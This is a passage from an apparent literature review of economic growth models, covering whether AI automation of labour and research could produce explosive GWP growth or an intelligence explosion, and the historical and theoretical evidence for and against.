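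Software may meet this higher threshold because returns to software research seem higher than returns to research in general. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If those returns persisted and nothing else slowed research, progress would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

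The evidence is weak, however. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, and the estimates come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. Some of the progress may have depended on that growth, so r could be lower on fixed hardware. And r must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Even a software explosion would at first multiply only the supply of AI labour, and its effect on GWP would depend on what that labour could do outside the computer.

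### Buying more workers without new ideas

Meeting the η + r condition says little about when growth becomes explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu's derivation also gives the scale exponent:

B = (η + r − 1) / (η + 1/β)

B is about 0.24 if η is 1 and β is 3.1, the value Roodman quotes from Bloom and colleagues. An economy growing at 3% a year would then take more than 120 years to reach 30% growth. If η were 0.7, just above the threshold, it would take about 1,500 years. Explosive growth this century therefore requires a starting growth rate much higher than 3%.

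Cheap AI workers could provide one, and Erdil and Besiroglu's other derivation shows how. It keeps technology constant, so there are no new ideas at all. The economy invests part of its output in AI workers and part in ordinary capital, which together produce more output to invest. Because both inputs are accumulable and η is 1, nothing slows the process down, and the economy grows at a constant rate that depends on how much people save and how much an AI worker costs. Using US output, employment and capital in 2019 to set the scale, they obtain

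growth rate ≈ 1,262 × saving rate / (cost per AI worker)^0.7

For the economy to grow 30% a year, the cost of adding one AI system that does as much work as an average employee must be below $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7). Erdil and Besiroglu put this cost at $15,000, which requires a saving rate of 20%, in line with past rates in Western countries.

The $15,000 is based on Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second and on the price of computing in 2023, when Nvidia's H100, then its flagship chip for data centres, cost about $30,000. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen by about 49% a year, with a range of 36% to 66%. Three years at that pace lower the 2023 cost per worker by a factor of 3.3, to about $4,500.

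| Assumption | Cost per AI worker | Saving rate needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Brain needs ten times as much computing, 2023 prices | $150,000 | 100% |
| Original estimate plus a $100,000 robot | $115,000 | 83% |
| Original estimate, 2023 prices | $15,000 | 20% |
| Original estimate after three years of cheaper chips | $4,500 | 9% |

The robot row uses Erdil and Besiroglu's rough price for an industrial robot, which they leave out of their own calculation. Mass production would probably make robots cheaper, and many jobs don't need one. Still, at prices near today's, the argument is far stronger for office work than for physical work.

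*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of AI itself has fallen even faster. The cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark has dropped five- to tenfold a year, because of better algorithms and competition as well as better chips. But reaching a benchmark score doesn't mean that an AI system can do a whole job, and until some system can, the worker that the model assumes isn't available at any price.

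The saving rates in the table are also too low because they ignore wear. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that if equipment lost 30% of its value a year, the required saving rate at their original cost would double to 40%. They also reach $15,000 by dividing the cost of a chip and its electricity by all the computing it does over three years. This gives the price of a worker for one year, but the model needs the price of a worker who lasts as long as the chip.

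By their own figures, an H100 does the work of 1.6 brains and costs $60,000 including three years of electricity, or $37,500 per worker. If a third of the chips wear out each year, 30% growth requires a saving rate of about 67% at 2023 prices. Chips are now 3.3 times cheaper, and if electricity costs per calculation have fallen as much, the required rate is about 29%. The argument was weaker in 2023 than it appeared, but falling prices have since removed most of that weakness.

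A delay of about three years between investment and working equipment would also reduce growth from 30% to about 19%. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this a minor correction compared with the other uncertainties, but 19% is below their own threshold for explosive growth. They also assume that the price of chips stays constant, though buying enough chips to staff an economy could raise it.

A more basic objection to growth without new ideas is that the existing population would have to consume ever more of the same products. When the number of people doubles, output can double without anyone becoming richer, because the new people consume the extra output. AI workers don't consume, so their output would have to go to the people already there. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this would make explosive growth harder if AI didn't speed up research. They reply that incomes within most countries are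 so unequal that raising everyone to the level of the richest residents would multiply output by orders of magnitude, with no new technology.

### Singularity, faster growth or a one-time jump

When η + r is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising and the equations lead to a singularity. If technology is fixed and the economy only copies AI workers, growth is higher but constant, so there is no singularity. Growth stays constant in this case only if η is exactly 1. With land's exponent at 0.05, growth from copying alone would eventually fade out, but the growth rate would halve only after the stocks of machines and AI workers had grown about a millionfold.

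Trammell and Korinek describe a case in between, in which machines do all the work in production but technology improves at a constant rate that AI can't change. If no inputs are fixed, the growth rate rises exponentially, but output never becomes infinite. If natural resources have a 5% share, growth settles at a constant rate instead, and each 1% of technological improvement supports about 20% growth in output, compared with about 1.5% growth in output per person when capital is the only input that can be accumulated.

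Automation might also raise output once without changing long-run growth. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which AI does 90% of tasks in practically unlimited amounts and people move into the remaining 10%. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. The tasks still done by people then limit output, and growth falls back. A hundredfold rise over 18 years would average about 30% a year, enough to count as explosive growth, but the same rise over 50 years would average less than 10% a year. The size of the jump also depends on how much AI labour there is. If AI added only nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise tenfold at most, even with every task automated.

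## Can the historical record tell explosive models from non-explosive ones?

Historical data can help a forecaster choose between growth models only if the models make different predictions about that data. Two models are observationally equivalent, for a given kind of data, if they assign the same probability to every possible set of observations, so no amount of that data can favour either one. Economists also use the term more loosely for models that fit the existing data about equally well, though better data might still distinguish them.

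Growth models face this problem in three ways. First, a hyperbola and a series of exponentials can both pass close to the estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE and then diverge. More accurate estimates might show which curve is closer to the truth.

Two mechanisms can also produce the same curve, in which case more accurate estimates wouldn't distinguish them. In Kremer's model the scale exponent for population is B = λ − βθ, where θ is land's exponent. Roodman estimates B at 0.56 for world population. If θ is one third, B is 0.56 when λ is 0.56 and β is zero, and also when λ is 1 and β is 1.32. Population follows the same path in both cases. But if β is zero, ideas never get harder to find, and AI research on software would accelerate even with a fixed stock of computers. If β is 1.32, r is only 0.76, which is too low for such acceleration. Roodman also lists theories of acceleration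 that don't depend on the number of inventors. In Kenneth Arrow's, productivity rises with accumulated investment, and in Ester Boserup's, crowding leads farmers to adopt better methods.

Finally, models can agree about everything before AI and disagree only about what happens once machines can do people's work. Let M be the number of AI workers, and suppose each can do any job:

Y = A · K^α · (L + M)^(1−α)

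In a rival model, AI workers can replace people in nine tasks out of ten but never in the tenth. When there are no AI workers (M = 0), both models reduce to the ordinary production function, so they assign the same probability to every observation from before AI and are observationally equivalent on that data. When M becomes large, the explosive model predicts explosive growth, while the rival predicts that the tenth task becomes a bottleneck. Only data from an economy that employs AI workers can distinguish the two models.

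### Guesses about ancient populations

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found very little evidence that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. Growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but a single change at that time explains the record at least as well as an acceleration lasting millennia.

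The main problem is that the historical data are unreliable. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economic historian Timothy Guinnane examined economists' usual source for historical populations, a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane considers most of its national figures before 1500, and many later ones, little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones also often inferred a country's population from their view of its economy, so using their figures to explain economic growth is partly circular.

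Other datasets provide only a limited check because several rely on the same atlas. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a supplement to the book What We Owe the Future, traces most of Kremer's figures to it. Angus Maddison, whose estimates underlie most work on historical GWP, also drew heavily on it for dates before 1500. Daron Acemoglu and Oded Galor did too in their work on long-run development, according to the Long Now Foundation. Published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman attributes this similarity to authors copying and adjusting one another's numbers.

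Estimates of GWP also need income per person, for which there is even less evidence. Maddison gives figures for only a few dates before 1500, and between those dates Roodman lets income rise and fall with population. As a result, world income per person in his series falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think that the Black Death raised incomes in Europe. The early part of the GWP series therefore contains little information beyond the population guesses.

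Whether population estimates show any acceleration in growth before 1500 can depend on a single uncertain figure. McEvedy and Jones put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. Only the figure for 1 CE varies in the table.

| World population in 1 CE | Annual growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Annual growth, 1 to 1500 CE |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.033% | 0.088% |
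| 170 million (McEvedy and Jones) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 231 million | 0.041% | 0.041% |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% |

If the true figure is 36% higher than the atlas's, the acceleration disappears, and if it is 50% higher, growth slowed. Roodman takes his margins of error from HYDE, a historical database for climate research, which gives a range of plus or minus 75% for 1 CE. Errors in the ancient figures hardly affect Roodman's explosion date, but they make it uncertain whether growth was already accelerating before 1500.

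Garfinkel also fitted the equation growth rate = s · P^B to world population P from 10,000 BCE to 1700. The confidence interval for B, about −0.2 to 0.5, includes zero, which would mean constant exponential growth, and almost reaches Roodman's estimate. B became significantly positive only when Garfinkel included data up to about 1750. Giving longer intervals more weight made B significant with an earlier end date, but mainly because of one observation, for 10,000 to 5000 BCE.

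Including the modern data does make B clearly positive, but this is weak evidence for a long acceleration, because any lasting rise in the growth rate, even a sudden one, can produce the same result. If population had not grown before 1700 and had grown at a steady 2% ever since, the regression would still find a positive B, because growth was faster when population was larger.

Kremer's theory has a similar weakness. It implies hyperbolic growth only if r is greater than θ, and Garfinkel notes that it may not predict such growth if a key parameter comes from newer data. With θ at one third and r at 0.32, r is slightly too low, though this value of r is a modern figure that may not apply to early farmers.

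### What radiocarbon dates add

Archaeologists can estimate how population changed without relying on the atlas by counting radiocarbon-dated remains from each period, since larger populations leave behind more charcoal, bone and other datable material. In the regional studies that Garfinkel read, population often surged within a few centuries or millennia, around the time intensive farming began, and then levelled off or fell. The surges came at different times in different regions, which looks more like a series of local transitions than a smooth worldwide acceleration.

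Population growth looks steady when averaged over longer periods. In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly estimated from 7,900 radiocarbon dates that the population of Wyoming and Colorado grew by an average of 0.041% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, doubling about every 1,700 years. They found similar rates in Australia and Europe, and early European farming populations grew no faster than American foraging populations. Over single centuries, though, population could rise or fall at more than ten times the long-run rate.

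Two other studies show that findings about population growth after farming arrived depend heavily on geographic scale. *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C* reports nearly continuous exponential growth for Europe and the Near East combined, with no lasting break when farming arrived. But *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* finds that population growth on the Japanese island of Kyushu changed considerably about 100 years after the earliest evidence of rice farming.

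Steady growth over 7,000 years seems to contradict hyperbolic growth, but how strongly depends on B. At 0.041% a year, the population of Wyoming and Colorado grew about eighteenfold. A hyperbola with the same start and end would fall below the exponential in between, by a factor of up to 2.5 if B is 1 and up to 1.7 if B is 0.55. The record stays within a factor of 1.5 of the exponential about 90% of the time, so a B of 1 should be clearly distinguishable from ordinary swings, but a B of 0.55 might not be. Also, if ideas spread between regions, a region's growth needn't depend on its own size.

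The dates need correcting, too, because older material has had longer to decay. The formula that Zahid and colleagues use gives remains from 13,000 years ago 2.4 times the weight of remains from 6,000 years ago. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* cautions that this correction lowers long-run growth estimates, and that the estimates also depend on how growth is calculated. In the European study, the correction cuts the rate from 0.044% to 0.034%. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who commented on Garfinkel's review, doubts that radiocarbon can track population growth at all when people are changing how they live and what they leave behind, as they were when farming began.

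### One acceleration or several jumps

Roodman, replying to Garfinkel, objected mainly that the review mostly tests whether B equals 1, as Kremer found. Growth is hyperbolic for any B above 0, so if B is positive but less than 1, the singularity would arrive more slowly but would still arrive. Garfinkel agreed that whether B exceeds 0 is the more important question. The radiocarbon evidence is much less useful for answering it.

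Roodman also objects to saying that a model "fits well" without stating how its errors should behave. Suppose y is population, f(t) is the curve and e is the error, so that y = f(t) + e. If e can be anything, every curve fits perfectly. The usual remedy is to require that errors be independent of one another, which makes it possible to detect a wrong curve. For example, if a curve levels off in 1950 while population keeps growing, every later error has the same sign, so the errors are not independent.

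Garfinkel accepted this as well and proposed a test. If the data were accurate, he would expect a fit to population from 5000 BCE to 1700, with realistic random shocks, to give a B not significantly below 0.5. Nobody can run that test properly with the existing data. Random shocks also make a hyperbolic model harder to refute, because they allow such a wide range of histories that few actual ones could contradict it. By Garfinkel's recollection, growth takes off before 1 CE in about a quarter of the histories that Roodman simulated from 10,000 BCE.

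Christiano prefers continuous acceleration because it needs fewer parameters. A simple hyperbola has three (s, B and a starting size), while three exponentials need six, a growth rate and a starting size for each. Extra parameters improve the fit even when the model is wrong. They also spread the model's prior probability over more possibilities, so any particular set of three exponentials starts out less likely than a particular hyperbola. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for comparing models, the three exponentials are preferable only if they make a series of 36 observations, the length of Roodman's, at least 216 times as probable as the hyperbola does (36 to the power 1.5).

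According to Christiano, three exponentials fit the period since 1500 badly, and the data are best for that period. Garfinkel replies that a transition between two kinds of economy could take centuries and needn't look like a sum of exponentials. This is fair, but a transition that can take any shape is as hard to refute as Roodman's noisy hyperbola.

They also disagree about how much the distant past should count. In Roodman's series, GWP doubled about seven times between 10,000 BCE and 1500 and about eight times since. If accelerations tend to come after a certain number of doublings, as Christiano assumes, the last five centuries contain slightly more evidence than the previous 115. If accelerations are equally likely in any year, the long early period matters far more. Counting by doublings gives more weight to the acceleration after 1500, which supports the hyperbola, but also to the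 slowdown of recent decades, which Christiano acknowledges is evidence against it.

Roodman concedes that growth may have accelerated in episodes, since his equation predicted too little growth during industrialisation. He gives significant weight to the possibility that there will be no more episodes, but points out that a series of them can also lead to a singularity. In Hanson's account, each new mode of growth was more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If every mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, each is far shorter than the last, so infinitely many modes would fit into a finite time.

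That argument requires the pattern to continue, and two jumps are weak evidence that it will. Garfinkel's conclusion is more modest. Because the growth rate has jumped twice, he would put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%, but he doesn't say when. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* adds that the theoretical argument for explosive growth from AI doesn't depend on which curve fits the past, although a poor fit would weaken it somewhat. The fit matters because a historical acceleration driven by population would show that the feedback loop in the models had once operated.

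### Theories in which the acceleration ends

Garfinkel leans towards a one-off transition for reasons that don't depend on population estimates. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, while China, with roughly thirty times as many people, made negligible technological progress. South Korea's economy has at times grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's, so institutions can evidently hold growth back for decades. Before fossil fuels, people got nearly all their energy from plants, which they ate, burned or fed to animals, and this limited how much energy each person could use.

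Some of this is consistent with Kremer's model, which covers the world as a whole and doesn't predict where a take-off begins. Christiano also argues that a long list of causes makes a sudden transition less likely, because someone then has to explain why they all changed together. If they changed at different times, growth would have risen gradually.

Some economic theories supply the missing explanation. In most of the models of the Industrial Revolution that Roodman reviews, people move from one way of producing goods to another as technology improves. In Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's 2002 version, farming needs land and industry doesn't. Productivity in each improves at its own constant rate, whatever the size of the population. At first industry is too unproductive to be worth using, so everyone farms and population growth absorbs the gains. Once industrial productivity passes a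 threshold, workers and capital move into industry, where a shortage of land no longer holds income down. Income per person then takes off, even though technological progress never speeds up in either sector, and its growth eventually settles at a steady rate.

Oded Galor and David Weil's "unified growth theory" of 2000 includes feedback from population to technology. As population grows, technology changes faster, which eventually raises the return to education enough that parents have fewer children and educate them more. This speeds up technological change further but slows population growth, and the economy settles into steady growth. In 2001 Jones fitted a related model to population and income per person since 25,000 BCE. In his model, as in Kremer's, more people have more ideas, so growth accelerates until rising incomes reduce fertility.

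All three theories can reproduce a long period of near-stagnation followed by a take-off and modern growth, so the take-off alone isn't evidence that growth will keep accelerating. In Jones's model, the acceleration ended because extra income no longer led to extra people, so AI workers and researchers could restart it. In Galor and Weil's model, much would depend on whether AI could replace educated people. Hansen and Prescott's model explains the Industrial Revolution without any lasting acceleration, and its technology improves at a fixed rate that AI can't change. But if machines could fully replace workers in industry, every industrial input could be accumulated, and growth would become explosive, rising further as technology improved.

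### How soon an acceleration would show

If old data can't tell explosive models from non-explosive ones, new data might, provided that an acceleration becomes visible early enough to be useful. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate how early that could be for AI that improves its own software. In their model, capability rises through separate improvements that arrive at random times, each multiplying it by the same factor. The average rate of arrival stays constant if progress is steady, but rises by a fixed percentage with each improvement if an explosion is under way, because better AI does research faster.

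An observer records when each improvement arrives, starting with the first, and must decide after a set number of improvements which process is operating. Li and colleagues find the smallest number that keeps the chance of a wrong answer at or below 5%, whichever process is real. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from Chan and colleagues, so the arrival rate is proportional to capability raised to the power 0.39. A 1% improvement in capability then raises the rate by about 0.4%, and doubling capability raises it by 31%. They start the process at a pace equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months.

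| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Increase in arrival rate by then | Average time left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 1.7 times | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 3 times | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 11 times | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 89 times | 0.3 months |

Small improvements reveal the explosion sooner, even though the observer needs more of them. Any one waiting time is mostly luck, and luck averages out far better over 130 waiting times than over nine. For small improvements, the number needed is about 3.2/ℓ^(2/3), where ℓ is the proportional rise in the arrival rate per improvement. After k improvements, the rate differs from the steady one by roughly kℓ, and the evidence from the next waiting time is proportional to the square of that difference.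 The total evidence after n improvements is therefore proportional to ℓ²n³, so if ℓ is eight times smaller, n has to be four times larger to give the same evidence.

Li and colleagues call these numbers illustrations because the test is far easier than the real task. Their observer knows the initial rate of progress and exactly how much it would accelerate, and sees every improvement as it happens. They suggest, but don't prove, that an observer who didn't know the initial rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number would be enough. The test also assumes that the acceleration began with the first observation. Repeating the test after every improvement would cause more false alarms.

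No one knows what counts as one improvement, either, although the answer changes the warning time from ten months to about a week. Li and colleagues give a recent example. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model, grouped into 372 families of related results. An observer could reasonably count the manuscripts, the families or only the results that later research builds on.

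An acceleration would appear later in GWP than in software. On a hyperbola with B at 0.55, growth takes 19 years to rise from 3% to 4.4%, a change that an ordinary boom could also produce. AI might cause a sharper rise, but it would start in a small part of the economy. Christiano imagines an automated sector that doubles every one to two years. At 1% of the economy, the sector adds only about half a percentage point to annual growth. Three to seven years later, it reaches 10% of the economy and adds about five points, which would be hard to miss. Records of the sector's own output could show the acceleration years before GWP did.

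## How much of a model's explosion comes from its assumptions?

Since the historical record can't choose between growth models, a forecast depends heavily on which equations the modeller picks. Economists have long argued about how far those equations build in the result. A single equation for technology is enough to follow the argument:

dA/dt = c · A^(1+ε)

The growth rate is then c · A^ε, so ε (epsilon) plays the same role for technology as B does for GWP. Zero gives exponential growth, and any positive value gives a singularity after 1/(ε × current growth rate) years. If ε is negative, the growth rate falls towards zero, though technology never stops improving. The table assumes an initial growth rate of 2% a year.

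| ε | Growth rate after 100 years | Technology after 100 years (today = 1) | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1% | 4 | never |
| −0.01 | 1.96% | 7.2 | never |
| 0 | 2% | 7.4 | never |
| 0.01 | 2.04% | 7.5 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 9.3 | 500 |
| 0.5 | infinite | infinite | 100 |

The sign of ε determines whether growth eventually explodes or fades, but the difference may not matter this century if ε is close to zero. For a hundred years, an economy with ε at 0.01 is almost indistinguishable from one with ε at −0.01. Saying that a model explodes is therefore not very informative without a date.

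### The case against exact exponents

Growth is steady only if ε is exactly zero, a knife-edge condition. Economists call the objection to relying on this condition the linearity critique, because when ε is zero the right side of the equation is linear in A, meaning exactly proportional to it.

The critique began with the endogenous growth models of the 1980s. Many of these produced lasting growth by assuming that returns to capital, defined broadly to include skills and knowledge, don't diminish. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, objected that this works only if returns are exactly constant. Robert Lucas had already pointed out that slightly diminishing returns would end permanent growth, and Solow showed that slightly increasing returns would make output infinite in a finite time. Suppose output is K^1.05, where K is capital, so that 20% more capital yields about 21% more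 output. This might be impossible to distinguish from constant returns. Yet if people invest 10% of output and the capital stock starts out equal to one year's output, output becomes infinite in about 200 years. Postponing this for a million years would require an exponent of 1.00001, which Solow considered too close to 1 to be believable.

Those figures imply that capital initially grows by 10% a year, which is much too fast for a rich country. If capital instead equals three years' output, it initially grows by 3.3% a year and the singularity is 600 years away. Solow warned against taking the date literally. The example weakens the case for permanently constant growth more than it helps predict when anything would happen.

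In 1995, Jones objected to Romer's model on empirical grounds. In that model β is zero, so the growth rate is proportional to research effort. But as *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* recounts, population and the share of people doing research both rose greatly over the last century, and growth did not. Jones therefore turned to the semi-endogenous models, in which β is positive. Other economists kept β at zero but assumed that a larger population spreads its research over more products, so that effort per product stays the same. Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, cites studies whose data fit such models at least approximately. Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, is less convinced, because observations of individual firms and industries have not yet confirmed that knowledge spills over to exactly the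 degree these models require.

Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) argue that the early models are more general than they appear, because the contribution of extra knowledge only needs to approach a positive constant in the long run. For example, if dA/dt = a·A^0.5 + b·A, the growth rate is a·A^(−0.5) + b, which falls towards b as technology improves, so any positive b eventually gives steady growth. The exponent on the last term must still be exactly one, so their argument weakens the condition without removing it.

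### Steady growth has to be put in too

Semi-endogenous models also have a linear equation, usually for population. Jones (1998), in *Population and Ideas*, argues that every growth model has a linear equation somewhere and that population is the most natural place for it, because people reproduce in proportion to their number. Solow doubted this too, replying in a passage quoted by Growiec that birth rates probably depend on population size and that fertility in rich societies is a social phenomenon. The worldwide fall in fertility supports Solow's view.

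Even constant population growth may not produce steady progress. In the model in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026), population growth sets the long-run rate of progress, but the economy may never settle at that rate. If existing knowledge makes new discoveries hard enough, innovation slows until it no longer replaces knowledge that has become obsolete. The stock of knowledge then shrinks, discoveries become easier, and innovation picks up again. Le Van and colleagues describe the parameter values behind their most complex cycles as a stress test, so the model shows that such cycles are possible but doesn't forecast them.

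Growiec proved in 2007 that any model needs a knife-edge condition to produce exponential growth, and in 2010 extended the proof to practically any pattern that a modeller specifies in advance, including an S-shaped curve that levels off. The proof covers all smooth equations, not only power laws, and shows that a tiny extra term will spoil any equation that produces a pattern exactly. For example, if an equation makes technology, A, grow without limit but never reach a singularity, adding φ·A² changes the outcome however small φ is. A positive φ causes a singularity, and a negative φ keeps technology below a ceiling.

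An exact power law is itself a special case among all possible equations, which weakens the critique as an argument for explosive growth. The critique makes steady growth look like a fluke because, among power laws, only one exponent produces steady growth while a whole range produces explosive growth.

Roodman makes a more specific argument about what happens when reinvested output increases every input. In his example, capital, population and education each have an exponent of 0.3, and a fixed stock of natural resources has the remaining 0.1. Investment adds to each of the first three and to technology, while depreciation reduces them. All four can grow at constant positive rates only if their contributions to one another's growth exactly offset diminishing returns. If λ is 1, this happens only when β is 10, the value at which η + r equals 1. Growth tends to explode if β is lower and dies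 out if it is higher. Roodman calculates a β of 4.0 from US data when spending measures research effort, which is well inside the explosive range.

Even there, the outcome depends on the starting point. Two of Roodman's simulations begin with a population of 1 and differ only in the initial amount of everything else, 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other. The first economy explodes around the year 1800. In the second, depreciation exceeds investment and the economy shrinks.

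Steady growth becomes possible again, and is stable for a wide range of parameters, if the modeller takes an input out of the feedback loop and assumes it grows at a constant rate. Solow's original model does this with technology, and semi-endogenous models do it with population. Roodman concludes that such models don't explain constant growth, because the modeller has assumed it.

So a forecaster who extends the 2% trend needs to justify it, just as one who predicts an explosion does. But Roodman's result doesn't show that an explosion is coming, because it applies only if every important input rises with output, and population in rich countries no longer does. Also, although perfectly steady growth requires an exact exponent, nearly steady growth doesn't, and it can last for centuries.

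### What an explosion requires

AI workers could bring labour back into the loop, but several other assumptions would also have to hold. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, forecasts such as Davidson's and Erdil and Besiroglu's rely on constant returns to capital, the assumption that Solow attacked. That is true only of steady growth from copying AI workers alone. Once better technology is also part of the loop, growth can accelerate even with diminishing returns, as long as η + r exceeds 1, so accelerating growth depends less on an exact value than steady growth does.

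A more serious concern is that the equations may not hold for an economy much larger than today's. With B at 0.55, growth rises from 3% to 30% once GWP is about 66 times its present size. That is a small extrapolation compared with the 46,000-fold increase in Roodman's series, although the curve's predictions for recent decades were already far off. With B at 0.24, the value for full automation and η at 1, GWP would have to grow about 15,000-fold. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries only about 9,000 times as much energy as people use, so the economy would hit that limit first unless it needed less energy per unit of output. But if cheap AI workers had already raised growth to 20%, GWP would only have to grow about fivefold for growth to reach 30%. The starting growth rate therefore matters far more here than how the power law behaves at infinity.

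Growth can accelerate without following a power law. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers the equation dA/dt = k·A·log(A), which might apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of their number because they learn a little from one another. The growth rate then increases without limit, but A remains finite at every date. In general, a singularity occurs only if the time needed for each further gain shrinks so quickly that infinitely many gains fit into a finite period. No finite stretch of data can establish this. If monthly growth rose by ten percentage points every month, from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, there would never be a singularity. Whether a singularity occurs matters little for explosive growth as Davidson defines it, because growth can exceed 30% a year either way.

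Limited natural resources could make output collapse, not just slow its growth. In Roodman's basic model, the resource stock is fixed and the economy still explodes. He then lets the stock renew itself by 0.1% a year while production uses it up. At first the stock grows, which brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. But as output takes off, production exhausts the stock and output falls to zero.

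With a resource exponent of 0.1, using up half the resources lowers output by only 7%, and the stock has to shrink to about a thousandth of its size before output halves. Output still collapses completely because the economy keeps depleting the stock until nothing is left. Nobody in the simulation conserves resources or looks for substitutes, and Roodman hopes this makes it unrealistic. The simulation does show that a model with accelerating growth doesn't have to reach infinity, so the fact that the simplest version does isn't grounds for rejecting all such models.

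Roodman's model, like Solow's, also fixes the share of output that people invest. Roodman considers this fairly harmless when an economy is settling into steady growth, but more of a problem when everything is changing quickly. People who expected to be much richer soon might save less now, or they might save more because returns were high. In Solow's example of increasing returns, growth would stop accelerating if the saving rate fell from 10% to 9.7% when capital first doubled, and by the same proportion at each later doubling. Saving would have to fall faster to have this effect in AI models, where increasing returns are stronger. Economists often replace fixed saving rates with a single household that plans perfectly for the infinite future, but Solow thought this added only implausibility and complexity.

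A minimum time for each round of improvement rules out a singularity but not necessarily an explosion. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. If it has a minimum, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, so technology stays finite however much each round adds. This may change little in practice, as an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, and the faster computers let them double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on. Computer speed would become infinite after four years. If no round can take less than a month, there is no singularity, but just before the four years are up, speed is still doubling every month, a rate of about 4,000-fold a year.

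Ord expects such a minimum because some rounds involve slow physical work. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, while training a new model takes months and replacing the machines that print chips could take decades. He therefore suggests that progress might accelerate from its human pace to a much faster exponential and eventually level off. Delays would be a greater obstacle to growth in GWP, which requires building things. If each round of investment raised output by half, growth of 30% a year would require each round to take no more than about a year and a half.

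### Full automation and the meaning of A

Whether AI progress counts as accelerating also depends on what A measures. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. But Ord points out that their odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Changing the scale in this way can't create or remove a singularity, as long as both measures can rise without limit.

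A singularity in one measure of progress may be quite ordinary if another measure of the same progress has a maximum. Suppose an AI system makes errors on 10% of tasks and the rate falls by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per error is 10 at first, 20 after five months and 100 after nine. After ten months it is infinite, but accuracy has only risen from 90% to 100%. Ord notes that time horizons, a widely used measure from the AI evaluator METR, are similar. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but the model could still lack other abilities.

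Models of self-improving software usually let A stand for efficiency, and an explosion then requires r > 1. Ord calls this a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, because the number of AI researchers grows but they don't get smarter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that in such models, quantity can substitute for quality, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

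The paper therefore separates efficiency from capability, which it defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Both depend on the level of technology, and an explosion requires returns above 1 for each. If only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks that still need people limit research progress. When capability alone improves quickly, the same computers are spread over more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow fast enough.

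In the model, progress can explode even though some tasks always need people, provided the share of those tasks keeps shrinking fast enough. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, the paper's central value, halving that share raises the maximum possible research output almost sixfold. If AI could never do some fixed share of the tasks, the maximum would stop rising and there would be no explosion.

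The central estimate of returns is 1.07 for efficiency, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. The estimate for capability, 3.45, is based on METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, with 46% of the growth attributed to better software. The paper assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. It estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

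These estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. In simulations that draw the inputs at random from plausible ranges, efficiency returns exceed 1 in 56% of cases, and both returns do in 49%. Adding the capability condition is a major change to the theory, but on these numbers it makes an explosion only slightly less likely. According to the paper, the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The result could still overstate how likely an explosion is, because the model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for training and experiments, which might run short even if AI labour didn't.

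Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. It also has the worst data, with published estimates of how fast it improves differing by a factor of ten. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model explodes, while knowing all the other inputs exactly would remove 24%.

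## How strong are the returns to research effort, and how are they measured?

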